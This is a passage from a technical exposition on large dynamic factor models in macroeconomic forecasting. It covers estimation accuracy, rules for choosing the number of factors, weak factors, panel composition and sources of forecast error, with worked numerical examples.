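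Barigozzi and Luciani prove that, with n series and T dates, the error in the estimated common component of one series at one date is of order 1/√n or 1/√T, whichever is larger, however fast n and T grow relative to each other. Bai derived the same rate for principal components, so modelling the dynamics changes only the constant. For the factors alone, Barigozzi and Luciani's rate is the larger of 1/√n and 1/T, apart from logarithms. In 2012 Doz, Giannone and Reichlin had proved only a slower rate, the larger of 1/√n and 1/T^¼. For 100 series and 480 months, the 2012 rate gives 0.21 and the newer one gives 0.10.

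In theory, the factors' dynamics should matter little in large panels, and simulations show the same as long as every static factor has its own shock. Barigozzi and Luciani simulated panels with four static factors, driven by either four shocks or two, in which the common component made up half the variance of each series. The table gives EM's recovery error divided by that of principal components, averaged over 1,000 replications. "Correlated" noise is correlated both across series and over time.

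| n | T | Four shocks, uncorrelated noise | Four shocks, correlated noise | Two shocks, uncorrelated noise | Two shocks, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With four shocks, EM gains almost nothing, and it does slightly worse when the noise is correlated. The filter should help most with small panels and persistent factors, but the design includes neither, so there is little to gain. Every panel has at least 50 series, and the factors keep at most about half their value from one period to the next.

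With two shocks, EM reduces the error by between a quarter and two-fifths, and the gain persists at n = 300. This is probably because principal components estimate four factor values in each period, although only two are free when there are two shocks. Both methods also estimate four loadings per series, so by a count of parameters, EM's error should be (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75 times that of principal components when n = T and the noise is uncorrelated. The simulated ratios are somewhat lower, perhaps because some combinations of the factors vary little and principal components estimate them poorly.

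The same count implies that this gain also shrinks if only n grows. For T = 100 and n = 1,000, the predicted ratio is 0.95, because most of the remaining error comes from the loadings. In the simulations, n and T grew together, which kept the factors' share of the error constant.

Maximum likelihood also gives noisier series less weight, as Bai and Li showed for the static model. Suppose 100 series have unit loadings on a factor with variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.5 for half of the series and 4.5 for the other half. The best weights leave noise with variance 0.0090 in the estimated factor, compared with about 0.0103 for principal components on standardised data. This 13% reduction does not shrink as the number of series grows. It is certain only if the noise is uncorrelated across series. When the noise is correlated, Barigozzi and Luciani find that either method can be more accurate.

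In the US data, the common components estimated by EM followed inflation and the federal funds rate more closely than those estimated by principal components. Barigozzi and Luciani count this in favour of EM, but it measures how closely the estimates fit the observed series, not how accurately they recover the true common component.

### Missing values and uneven release dates

Statistical agencies publish different series on different days, so the latest rows of a real panel are full of gaps. Principal components need a complete table, and the analyst has to drop the incomplete months or fill the gaps first. The Kalman filter just leaves the missing series out of the measurement equation for that month. In the M-step, the regression for each series uses only the months with data. Barigozzi and Luciani (2019), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Non-Stationary Large Approximate Dynamic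 Factor Models*, call the ability to handle missing values crucial for using the model in real time. (They also show that the common component keeps the same rate when the factors contain stochastic trends, provided the noise is stationary.)

This example uses the one-factor panel with 100 series and a = 0.9, and assumes that last month's data are complete. As this month's figures come out, the error variance of the estimated factor changes as follows.

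| Series published so far | Weight on them | Filter | Published series alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.198 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 |

Before any figures are published, the filter's forecast removes 80% of the uncertainty about the factor. The first five series halve what is left. Multiplying the estimated factor by the loading of an unpublished series gives an estimate of that series' common component. How much the filter improves on using the published series alone depends on how many have been published, not on the size of the panel. When only five have been published, past data improve the estimate about as much in a panel of 1,000 series as in this one.

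## How many factors should be kept?

The estimators described so far take the number of factors as given, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the data. This is hard because r and q are the numbers of eigenvalues that grow without limit as n goes to infinity, and the forecaster has only one panel, whose eigenvalues are all finite.

Sampling error makes the list of eigenvalues harder to interpret. If a panel contains only independent noise with variance 1, all the eigenvalues of its true covariance matrix equal 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are spread out, and the largest is about (√n + √T)²/T, which is 4 when n = T and 9 for 400 series and 100 periods. Classical significance tests do not solve the problem, because Bai and Ng cite evidence that the number of significant factors in likelihood ratio tests rises with n, even when the true number is fixed.

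### A penalty for each factor

Bai and Ng choose the number of factors p that minimises

ln V(p) + p × g, where g = [(n + T)/(nT)] × ln min(n, T).

V(p), the fit error of p principal components, is the sum of all the eigenvalues after the p-th, divided by n. It falls whenever p rises, even if the extra factor fits only noise, so the penalty g has to outweigh the drop from fitting noise.

Suppose n = T = 100 and the data are standardised, so the eigenvalues add up to 100. The six largest are 30, 12, 6, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and g is 0.092.

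| p | p-th eigenvalue | V(p) | ln V(p) | Penalty | Criterion | p-th eigenvalue ÷ next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 0.700 | −0.357 | 0.092 | −0.265 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.580 | −0.545 | 0.184 | −0.361 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.520 | −0.654 | 0.276 | **−0.378** | **2.86** |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.499 | −0.695 | 0.368 | −0.327 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.479 | −0.736 | 0.461 | −0.276 | 1.05 |

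The criterion is lowest at p = 3. Adding a factor lowers it only if that factor explains more than 1 − e^(−g), or 8.8% here, of the variance that the earlier factors leave unexplained. The third factor explains 6 of the remaining 58, or 10.3%, but the fourth explains only 2.1 of 52, or 4.0%.

Bai and Ng prove that the chosen number equals r with probability approaching one if the penalty meets two conditions:

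- g goes to zero. A pervasive factor explains a fixed share of the variance however large the panel is, so its contribution eventually exceeds the penalty.
- g × min(n, T) goes to infinity. A superfluous factor lowers V by an amount of order 1/min(n, T), so the penalty eventually exceeds this reduction.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard rule for choosing regressors in a time-series model, fails the second condition. Its penalty is 2/T times the noise variance. When n = T = 100, the penalty is 0.02 times the noise variance, but a superfluous factor lowers V by about 0.04 times the noise variance. In Bai and Ng's simulations of panels this size with one true factor, the AIC always chose eight factors, the maximum allowed, while the criterion above always chose one.

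An additional factor needs a larger penalty than its roughly n + T free parameters suggest. Onatski shows that a superfluous factor absorbs (√n + √T)² units of noise, which is twice n + T when n = T, because principal components estimation selects the direction that fits the noise best out of all possible directions.

Ammon and colleagues prove that penalties that meet the two conditions also give the correct total number of factors for a panel in levels whose factors have long memory. A penalty that is too heavy may exclude the stationary factors but keep the nonstationary ones, which have larger eigenvalues.

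### The largest ratio

Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, use no penalty. They divide each eigenvalue by the next and choose the position where the ratio is largest. If all the factors are pervasive, the ratio between two factor eigenvalues levels off as the panel grows, and the ratio between two noise eigenvalues stays close to 1. Only the ratio of the last factor eigenvalue to the first noise eigenvalue keeps growing. In the last column of the table, the largest ratio is 6/2.1 = 2.86, so this rule also gives three factors.

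A small change in the eigenvalues can break this agreement. If the third eigenvalue falls from 6 to 5 and the difference is spread over the eigenvalues after the sixth, the third factor explains 5/58 = 8.6% of the remaining variance. This is just under the threshold, so the penalty criterion chooses two factors. The largest ratio becomes 30/12 = 2.5, ahead of 12/5 and 5/2.1, so the ratio rule chooses one. Another of Bai and Ng's penalties, which replaces ln min(n, T) with ln[nT/(n + T)], lowers the threshold to 7.5% and still chooses three. The three rules disagree on this panel even though all are statistically consistent.

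### Counting dynamic factors

The analyst chooses q using the eigenvalues of the spectral density, summed over frequencies. Marc Hallin and Roman Liška proposed the main method in 2007. It starts from the fact that multiplying a valid penalty by any positive constant c gives another valid penalty, so the theory does not determine which c to use. In the example above, the penalty criterion gives three factors for c = 1, two for c = 1.5 and one for c = 3.

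Hallin and Liška choose c by watching how the count changes as the panel grows. In the description of Barigozzi and Hallin, the procedure works as follows:

1. Put the series in some order and form subpanels from the first m series, with m increasing in steps up to n.
2. Estimate the spectral density of each subpanel and its eigenvalues λ̂ⱼ(θ).
3. For a given c, find the p that minimises the sum over j > p of the integral of λ̂ⱼ(θ) over all frequencies, plus p × c × a penalty that depends on m.
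4. Repeat step 3 for a range of values of c, and pick one for which the chosen p changes least as m grows.
5. Use the p chosen for the full panel with that c.

The integrals in step 3 measure the variance that p dynamic factors leave unexplained. If c is too large, the method misses factors in small subpanels and finds them as m grows, so the count rises. If c is too small, the method counts noise as factors in small subpanels, and the count falls as m grows. A stable count suggests that c is about right.

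Lucia Alessi, Matteo Barigozzi and Marco Capasso adapted the method to r in 2010, and this static version is easier to illustrate. Suppose the eigenvalues starting with 30, 12 and 6 come from three factors and independent noise, and every subpanel has a similar mix of loadings. For T = 100, the penalty criterion should give roughly these counts.

| c | m = 25 | m = 50 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
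| 0.55 | Maximum allowed | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With c = 0.8 the count is stable at 3, the correct value. With c = 1.3 it is stable at 2, because even the full panel is too small for the third factor to outweigh such a heavy penalty. Very small values of c also give a stable count, but at the maximum. The usual convention is to raise c from zero and take the first stable count below the maximum, which is 3 here.

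The result can depend on the order of the series. If a data provider lists employment series first, the small subpanels may contain only those. Barigozzi and Hallin recommend averaging the eigenvalues for each m over several random orderings before applying the penalty, and report that the average stabilizes after a few orderings. Rules that use only the eigenvalues of the full panel do not have this problem. One such rule, from *Eigenvalue Ratio Estimators for the Number of Dynamic Factors* by Cavicchioli, Forni and colleagues, extends the ratio idea to the spectral density and so avoids choosing c.

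### Components and lags in ODPC

A user of one-sided dynamic principal components has to choose the number of components and the number of lags for each. Peña, Smucler and Yohai (2022), in *One-Sided Dynamic Principal Components*, the manual for their software, adapt a penalty of Bai and Ng for this purpose. They use the same number of lags k to build a component and to reconstruct the panel from it. For the first component, the criterion is

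ln(fit error) + (k + 1) × ln M / M, where M is the smaller of n and T − 2k.

The search adds one component at a time. It picks the k with the lowest criterion value, fixes the first component, and then fits a second to the residuals, again trying each possible k. The penalty now multiplies ln M / M by the sum of k + 1 over both components. If the best value with two components is higher than with one, the search stops and keeps one. Otherwise it tries a third.

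For n = T = 100, suppose the fit error is 0.55 with one lag, 0.53 with two and 0.52 with three. The criterion is then −0.504, −0.492 and −0.461, so the search picks one lag. If adding a second component with one lag reduces the fit error to 0.51, the criterion rises to −0.486. If more lags do no better, the search keeps a single component.

This criterion penalizes an extra lag about as heavily as an extra static factor, although the lag reuses a component already in the model. It may therefore select too few lags when their effects are small.

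The software also offers a search that minimises forecast error directly. For each candidate k, it repeatedly fits the component to data that stop short of the end of the sample, forecasts the panel h periods ahead, and averages the squared errors. This takes much longer, since five candidate values of k and twelve forecast dates require 60 fits for each component. It also serves a different purpose, because a factor can be pervasive and still be useless for forecasting a particular series, as Bai and Ng point out. In the original ODPC article, Peña and colleagues suggested both this search and an earlier information criterion, but left comparing their performance to later research.

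### What a wrong count costs

Onatski works out how the recovery error of principal components depends on the number of factors kept. For independent noise with variance s², and factors that are well above the noise, the expected changes are approximately:

- Each true factor that the analyst keeps adds s²(1/n + 1/T), the usual cost of estimating it.
- Each true factor that the analyst leaves out adds the average variance it contributes to the series.
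- Each superfluous factor adds s²(√n + √T)²/(nT).

Take n = T = 100, noise variance 1, and two true factors that contribute average variances of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Factors kept | Variance missed | Cost of estimating true factors | Cost of superfluous factors | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
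| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Leaving out the weaker factor adds as much error as keeping two superfluous ones, and leaving out both true factors adds far more. The error from a superfluous factor also shrinks as the panel grows, to 0.0225 with 400 series and 100 periods and 0.004 when n = T = 1,000, while the error from a missed factor does not. For recovering the common component, keeping one factor too many is therefore usually safer than keeping one too few, unless the doubtful factor is very weak.

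When the noise is correlated, an unnecessary factor adds about its sample eigenvalue divided by n. In the first example, a fourth factor would add 2.1/100 = 0.021.

A true factor can be so weak that including it increases the recovery error. Onatski's approximation for factors close to the noise adds a term for errors in the factor's estimated direction. A factor that contributes an average variance d is then worth keeping only if

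d > s²(1/n + 1/T) + 3s⁴/(nTd).

With noise variance 1 and n = T = 100, d has to exceed 0.03. The best number of factors for recovering the common component can therefore be lower than the true number. Onatski finds a possible example in monthly excess stock returns, where his estimates imply that adding a third factor to a two-factor model makes the estimated common component less accurate for 2001–2012 but more accurate for 1989–2000.

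### Why a consistent criterion can miss factors

Consistency guarantees the right count in a large enough panel, but how large depends on the weakest factor. For a panel with one factor and independent noise of variance 1, Onatski's approximations give three thresholds for the average variance that the factor contributes.

| n = T | Eigenvalue separates from the noise | Keeping the factor reduces the recovery error | The penalty criterion counts it |
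|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

All three thresholds go to zero, as consistency requires. But in a panel of 100 series and 100 periods, the criterion will typically miss a factor that contributes 0.06. Leaving that factor out adds 0.06 to the recovery error, while keeping it would add only about 0.025. The penalty is well above the level that would minimise the recovery error because it is designed to rule out superfluous factors with near certainty.

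Simulations by Bai and Ng show the same problem with several factors. In one experiment, five equally strong factors accounted for 40% of the variance, and the noise variance was twice as high in every other period. With 100 series, the criterion chose an average of 3.4 factors for 40 periods, 4.2 for 60 and 4.8 for 100. With 40 periods, it counts the fifth factor only if that factor explains more than 12.1% of the variance left by the other four, or about 8.2% of the total, and on average the factor contributes only 8%. In very small panels, the criterion can choose too many factors. With 10 series and 50 periods, it chose the maximum of eight whether the true number was one, three or five.

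According to Barigozzi and Hallin, these methods in practice separate eigenvalues that grow quickly from those that grow slowly, whether or not the slow ones are bounded. Eigenvalues of 0.05n and 0.5n both diverge, but in a panel of 100 series the first is only 5, not far above the noise, so the methods can miss its factor. A missed factor becomes part of the estimated idiosyncratic component, and a forecaster can still capture some of its movements by forecasting that component too. A high count does not rule out further weak factors, even in the large panel of US macroeconomic data where the standard criteria find as many as eight.

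## Does adding more series always help?

Adding series reduces the error in the estimated factors as long as the new series resemble the old ones in how strongly they respond to the factors and how independent their noise is. But economists tend to start with the main indicators of output, employment and prices, then add more detailed series from the same categories, which may respond less to the factors and share noise with series already in the panel.

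### Noisy series and copies

Suppose 20 series each equal a factor with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 1. Their average has noise variance 0.05. Adding 20 series of the same form but with noise variance 4 raises the noise variance of the simple average to 0.0625. The new series still contain information, and weighting each series by the inverse of its noise variance would reduce the noise variance of the average to 0.04. Principal components on standardised data come close, at 0.042, because they give noisier series less weight.

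Shared noise harms the factor estimate more. Suppose instead that the 20 new series are copies of series 1, including its noise. They add no information, but their shared noise increases the variance of any weighted sum that gives them large weights, so the leading eigenvector shifts towards them. The noise variance in the estimated factor rises from 0.05 to 0.42.

Real panels contain many closely related series. Among 147 monthly US series, Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, found 115 whose idiosyncratic part had a correlation above 0.5 with that of another series. For two stock price indices, the correlation was 0.99.

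### Boivin and Ng's experiments

Boivin and Ng first simulated 12,150 panel designs, 1,000 times each. Every panel had 20 to 60 clean series with uncorrelated noise, up to 15 series with much more noise, and up to 60 series whose noise was correlated with that of clean series. They measured the share of the true factors' variance that the estimated factors explained, then regressed this share on the design's features. Other things equal, each additional series with correlated noise lowered the share, by about half a percentage point at first.

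They conclude that the effect of noisy series turns negative at around 22. By their coefficients, however, each additional noisy series does harm after about 11, and by 22 that harm has cancelled the earlier gain. Neither number is a rule for building panels, because no simulated panel had more than 15 noisy series, and the regression holds constant the average share of variance due to the factors, which adding noisy series reduces.

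Their second experiment had no correlated noise and two factors, which they compare to a real and a nominal factor. The last two columns below each cover a target driven by one of the factors. They give the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the best possible forecast, divided by the sum of squares of the best possible forecast.

| Panel | Factors kept | Share of factor variance explained | Gap, real target | Gap, nominal target |
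|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nominal series | 1 | 0.464 | 0.991 | 0.284 |
| 20 real and 20 nominal series | 2 | 0.944 | 0.185 | 0.300 |
| The same 40, plus 40 of pure noise | 2 | 0.942 | 0.187 | 0.304 |
| The same 40, plus 40 with small loadings, mainly nominal | 2 | 0.955 | 0.187 | 0.253 |
| All types, 140 series | 2 | 0.954 | 0.186 | 0.252 |
| All types, 140 series | 1 | 0.502 | 0.594 | 0.838 |

Going from 40 series to 140 barely improves the factor estimates, but it does no harm if the forecaster keeps both factors. The large losses come from keeping only one factor when the factor that matters for the target is not the dominant one in the panel. A forecaster who predicts the nominal target with a single factor does far better with 20 nominal series than with all 140, but with two factors the full panel gives better forecasts.

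Boivin and Ng then forecast eight US series 12 months ahead, using data from 1959 to 1998. They dropped every series whose residual was the most or second most correlated with another's, which left 33 of the 147. For four measures of real activity, the average forecast error relative to an autoregression was 0.723 with the 33 series and 0.759 with all 147. For four price series, it was 0.811 with the 33 and 0.808 with all 147.

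This is weaker evidence for small panels than it looks. The selection used residuals from the whole sample, which a forecaster in 1980 would not have had. Updating the selection as the data came in gave 0.752 for real activity and raised the figure for prices to 0.851. The result also depends on the number of factors used to compute the residuals. With three instead of six, the 33 series chosen from the full sample gave 0.937 for real activity. Keeping all the series but giving less weight to those with correlated residuals was more reliable. It gave 0.719 and 0.743 for real activity in the two cases, and the figures for prices barely changed.

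In simulations by Alvarez, Camacho and Perez-Quiros (*Finite Sample Performance of Small versus Large Scale Dynamic Factor Models*), small models also gave better factor estimates and forecasts than large ones when noise was highly correlated within categories, when the panel contained too many series from one category, and especially when the factors or the noise were very persistent.

### How useless series hide a factor

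Forty series of pure noise did almost no harm in the second experiment, but thousands can. Suppose there is one factor with variance 1 and independent noise with variance 1, and write S for the sum of the squared loadings, as before. In a large panel, random matrix theory puts the squared correlation between the estimated and the true factor at about

(S² − n/T)/(S² + S)

if S² is greater than n/T, and at zero otherwise. With a very long sample this becomes S/(S + 1), the accuracy of a forecaster who knows the covariances. In a shorter sample every useless series adds to n/T and nothing to S, because the estimated eigenvector gives each of them a small weight by accident.

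This example starts with 12 series with loadings of 0.5, so S = 3, and adds series that do not load on the factor. With 100 periods, the approximate results are as follows.

| Series in the panel | Squared correlation with the true factor |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.33 |
| 900 or more | 0 |

### Weak factors

A factor is weak if its eigenvalue grows like nᵃ with a below 1. (Gersing and colleagues use "weak common component" for something different, which concerns lags that average out at each date.) A factor can be weak because every series has a small loading that shrinks as the panel grows, or because the factor affects only some of the series. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (Freyaldenhoven, 2019) studies the second case and gives the example of a factor specific to an industry that contains √n of the n assets in the panel. If each loading in the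 industry is 1, the eigenvalue is √n and a = 1/2.

The factor's eigenvalue is the total variance it contributes to the panel. Dividing by n gives the average per series, which shrinks like nᵃ⁻¹. The average recovery error therefore goes to zero even for a forecaster who ignores the factor. In the table, the eigenvalue is 2nᵃ, the noise is independent with variance 1, and T = n. The last two columns use the formula above to calculate the share of the factor's own variance that principal components fail to recover.

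| a | Average variance per series, n = 100 | Average variance per series, n = 10,000 | Factor not recovered, n = 100 | Factor not recovered, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 16% | 5% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the average recovery error becomes negligible as the panel grows, but half of the factor's variance is never recovered. The average error is small because almost no series depends on the factor. For someone forecasting one of the few series that do, adding more series does not reduce the loss.

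### When do principal components fail?

Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, prove that the average recovery error is of order 1/n + 1/T for every a above 0, the same as for strong factors. The earlier argument for principal components explains why, since its bound depends only on the size of the noise matrix and the number of factors, not on the loadings.

A more demanding test compares the error with the variance there is to recover. Dividing 1/n + 1/T by nᵃ⁻¹ gives

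n⁻ᵃ + n¹⁻ᵃ/T,

which goes to zero if a is positive and T grows faster than n¹⁻ᵃ. Bai and Ng impose exactly this condition on the sample size. For 1,000 series and 480 months, n¹⁻ᵃ/T is 0.07 when a = 1/2 and 0.37 when a = 1/4. Some of their other results need stronger factors.

| What principal components achieve | Strength required |
|---|---|
| Recover the space of the factors, on average over time | a > 0 |
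| Recover the loadings of one series | a > 0 |
| Recover the factors at one date | a > 1/3 |
| Normal approximations for factors, loadings and common component | a > 1/2, and further conditions on n and T |

If the factors differ in strength, the weakest one has to meet these requirements.

Onatski showed the failure at a = 0 in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*. He assumed that the factors' explanatory power stays comparable to that of the noise as the panel grows. The principal components estimator is then inconsistent, and he derived formulas for the size of its error. His result agrees with the last row of the weak-factor table and does not contradict Bai and Ng, who require the eigenvalues to grow like some positive power of n.

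According to Barigozzi and Hallin, Freyaldenhoven showed that principal components recover only factors with a > 1/2. He assumes that n/T approaches a constant and that the largest eigenvalue of the noise's sample covariance matrix stays bounded. Under those assumptions, however, a standard bound on singular vectors implies that the average squared error in estimating the factor space is at most of order n⁻ᵃ. This goes to zero for every positive a, so 1/2 cannot be a general threshold for average recovery.

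The requirement that a exceed 1/2 can arise when estimating the factor at a single date. When n and T grow in proportion, the estimated eigenvector has an error of size about n^(−a/2), and the n noise terms at one date form a vector of length about √n. In the worst case, the error and the noise vector point in the same direction. Dividing their product by the square root of the eigenvalue, about n^(a/2), gives an error in that date's factor of order n^(½−a), which vanishes only if a exceeds 1/2. If the eigenvector's error is nearly unrelated to that date's noise, it contributes only about n⁻ᵃ.

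The threshold therefore depends on how much dependence in the noise a proof allows. *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (Choi and Yuan, 2024) restricts that dependence and proves consistency and asymptotic normality for any a between 0 and 1. The proof uses leave-one-out estimates, which omit part of the data so that the noise in that part cannot affect the estimate.

Freyaldenhoven also gives an economic reason why 1/2 matters. In an economy of n equal firms, independent shocks to each firm give average growth a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A shock of the same size that hits all nᵃ firms in a sector moves the average by nᵃ⁻¹. With 10,000 firms, the independent shocks contribute 0.01, and so does a shock to a sector of 100 firms (a = 1/2). Only shocks to larger sectors matter for the aggregate, because the independent shocks outweigh those to smaller sectors. But a factor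 too small to move GDP may still be the main influence on a series someone wants to forecast.

### Weighting by autocovariances

If the factors are persistent and the noise is not, covariances between different periods can separate the two better than covariances within a period. Lyu and Yuan (2026), in *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA*, take the leading eigenvectors of a symmetrized weighted sum of the sample covariance and autocovariance matrices, rather than of the sample covariance matrix alone.

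Suppose that 10 of 100 series load on a factor with a month-to-month correlation of 0.9, and that the noise terms in 30 other series have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The 10 loadings are all 1, as are the variances of the factor and the noise terms. In the covariance matrix, the factor's eigenvalue is 11 and the largest eigenvalue from the correlated noise is 15.5, so the first principal component picks up that noise. If the noise is uncorrelated over time, it contributes nothing to the lag-one autocovariance matrix. The factor's eigenvalue in that matrix is 9, and the leading eigenvector finds the factor.

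The method depends on that contrast in persistence. If the group's noise has a month-to-month correlation of φ, its eigenvalue at lag one is 15.5φ, which is greater than 9 once φ exceeds 0.58. If the factor were white noise, the method could not detect it from the autocovariances. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Regularized Estimation of Loading Matrix in Factor Models for High-Dimensional Time Series*, describe two common ways to tell factors from noise, which define the common component differently. One requires factors to affect most of the series and lets the noise be weakly correlated, both across series and over time. The other, used here, assigns all the persistence to the factors and lets the noise be strongly correlated across series as long as it is uncorrelated over time.

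Lyu and Yuan allow the noise to have some persistence, because the weights can combine several lags. They choose the weights by cross-validation. They hide a random subset of the data, fit the model to the rest with each candidate set of weights, and keep the set that best predicts the hidden values. In the example, this could pick the wrong weights if the forecaster keeps only one component. The group's shared noise accounts for a variance of 15 in the panel and the factor for only 10, so a component that captures the shared noise predicts the hidden values better on average than one that captures the factor. Keeping two components would avoid this problem.

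Their theorems, which assume the number of factors is known, show that suitable weights can restore consistency for much weaker factors when the noise is dependent. They also report gains over ordinary principal components in simulated and real data. Under some conditions, the method can be consistent even when the sum of squared loadings goes to zero. With independent noise, it can only improve the estimates of the loadings, because even a forecaster who knows the loadings recovers only S/(S + 1) of the factor's variance from one date's data.

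### Choosing predictors for a target

A forecaster with a particular target can use it to decide which series to keep. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, do this for quarterly targets and monthly predictors:

1. Multiply each predictor by its slope in a regression of the target on that predictor.
2. Select the predictors most closely related to the target and extract one factor from them by principal components.
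3. Remove that factor's contribution from the data, then repeat step 2 for the next factor.

Their theory allows the eigenvalues to grow more slowly than Bai and Ng require. It assumes that all the relevant factors are pervasive within some subset of the predictors, and that the size of this subset grows without limit. They acknowledge that no method of this kind recovers a factor whose eigenvalue is of the same order as those of the noise.

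In the earlier example, perfect selection would raise the squared correlation from 0 with all 1,000 series to 0.74 with the 12 that matter. Actual selection uses sample correlations, which have a standard error of about 0.1 when T = 100. If the factor explains half of the target's variance, each of the 12 series has a true correlation of 0.32 with the target. A cut-off at that level would keep about six of them, along with one or two of the 988 useless series. If the factor explains a tenth of the target's variance, the true correlation is 0.14, and a cut-off there would keep about six useful series and about 155 useless ones. So when a factor is weak in the panel, selection works well only if the factor is important for the target.

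Hounyo and Li simulated three settings, with factors ranging from strong to weak, and found that their method forecast better than its competitors, especially when weak factors dominated. All three settings included irrelevant factors, which the method is designed to remove, so the simulations do not show how much accuracy selection loses when there are none to remove. Hounyo and Li also report better forecasts for eight US targets, using more than 1,500 predictors. The method recovers only the factors that matter for one target, not the whole common component, and another target would lead to different factors.

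### Can factors be weak if the order is arbitrary?

Barigozzi and Hallin object to the idea of a factor whose eigenvalue grows like nᵃ. They argue that the series in a panel, unlike points in time, have no natural order. The series may be listed alphabetically, for example, and no conclusion should depend on that.

The order in which the same series are added can change how the factor's eigenvalue appears to grow. In one example, a panel has 240 series and one factor, with loadings of 0.25 for a third of the series, 1 for another third and about 1.39 for the rest. If the series with the largest loadings come first, the first 80 produce 65% of the final eigenvalue, and growth appears to slow as the panel expands. If those with the smallest loadings come first, the first 80 produce 2%, and growth appears to accelerate. Alternating large and small loadings makes growth nearly linear.

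To capture the idea that the order of the series doesn't matter, they assume that the series are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering has the same probability distribution. They then argue that each new series adds the same expected amount to an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue must either stay bounded or grow in proportion to n, which rules out weak factors.

Exchangeability does not imply that each added series raises the largest eigenvalue by the same expected amount. Suppose the panel is pure noise and each series independently has a variance of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The largest eigenvalue is then the largest variance, whose expected value is 1.5 with one series, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three, so each added series contributes less. Exchangeability does still imply that a factor is either pervasive or absent, at least when the loadings have finite variance. By de Finetti's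 theorem, an infinite exchangeable collection behaves like independent draws from one distribution, so the average squared loading converges to its expected value. The factor is pervasive if that value is positive; otherwise every loading is zero and there is no factor.

Barigozzi and Hallin also examined 126 monthly US series from April 1959 to March 2024, for which standard criteria choose eight factors. They put the series in 100 random orders and computed the eigenvalues as the panel grew from one series to 126. The eight corresponding eigenvalues all grew roughly in a straight line, the last two or three with small slopes. Barigozzi and Hallin warn against reading those small slopes as signs of weak factors.

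This exercise cannot rule out weak factors, because adding series in random order produces nearly linear growth in any panel. If a factor affects only 12 of the 126 series, a random half of the panel contains, on average, six of them and half of the factor's sum of squared loadings. Growth within the 126 series would look the same even if the next thousand series were unrelated to the factor.

The argument requires future series to resemble the present ones, which is a stronger claim than that the present order is arbitrary. Panels with blocks are the clearest exception. When series belong to industries or countries, a larger panel may bring in new blocks instead of extending the old ones, and Barigozzi and Hallin accept that order can then matter. They observe that nearly all of Freyaldenhoven's examples have this structure, though, as explained earlier, they would hold a block's share of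 the panel fixed. Researchers also assemble macroeconomic panels themselves rather than drawing series at random, as Boivin and Ng point out, and series added late may well be noisier than those chosen first.

Weak-factor theory can also be useful when every factor is pervasive. Onatski introduced his framework to approximate how principal components behave in a finite panel, and that behavior does not depend on what additional series would look like. Suppose 12 of the 500 series in a panel have loadings of 0.5 on a factor, and larger panels would keep the same proportion. The factor is then pervasive, and its eigenvalue S is 0.006n. For T = 100, an approximation that treats n/T as negligible next to S² gives a squared correlation of 0.75 between the estimated and true factors. The formula that keeps the n/T term gives 0.33. With 50,000 series in the same proportions, both would exceed 0.99.

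## How well does the recovered common part forecast?

Future values of a series depend on shocks that have not happened yet and on its own idiosyncratic movements. A larger panel improves the estimate of today's common component, but it does little to help predict those shocks or movements.

### Three sources of error

Let χ* be the best forecast of series i's common component h periods ahead that anyone could make from the true factors up to date T. Let χ̂ be the forecast actually made from the estimated factors, and ê the forecast of the idiosyncratic component. The error in forecasting the series is then

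(χᵢ,T₊ₕ − χ*) + (eᵢ,T₊ₕ − ê) + (χ* − χ̂).

The first term comes from future common shocks, the second is the part of the idiosyncratic component that the forecaster failed to predict, and the third is estimation error.

In the one-factor panel from the section on factor dynamics, the factor and the noise each have variance 1, and next month's factor is 0.9 times today's plus a shock with variance 0.19. The noise is independent across series and over time. If the forecaster regresses the series on last month's estimated factor, the variance of the estimation error is about 0.81/(n + 1) from estimating the factor plus 1.19/T from estimating the regression coefficient.

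| n | T | Future common shocks | Idiosyncratic part | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.093 | 1.283 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.208 |
| 100 | 480 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.200 |
| 1,000 | 480 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.003 | 1.193 |
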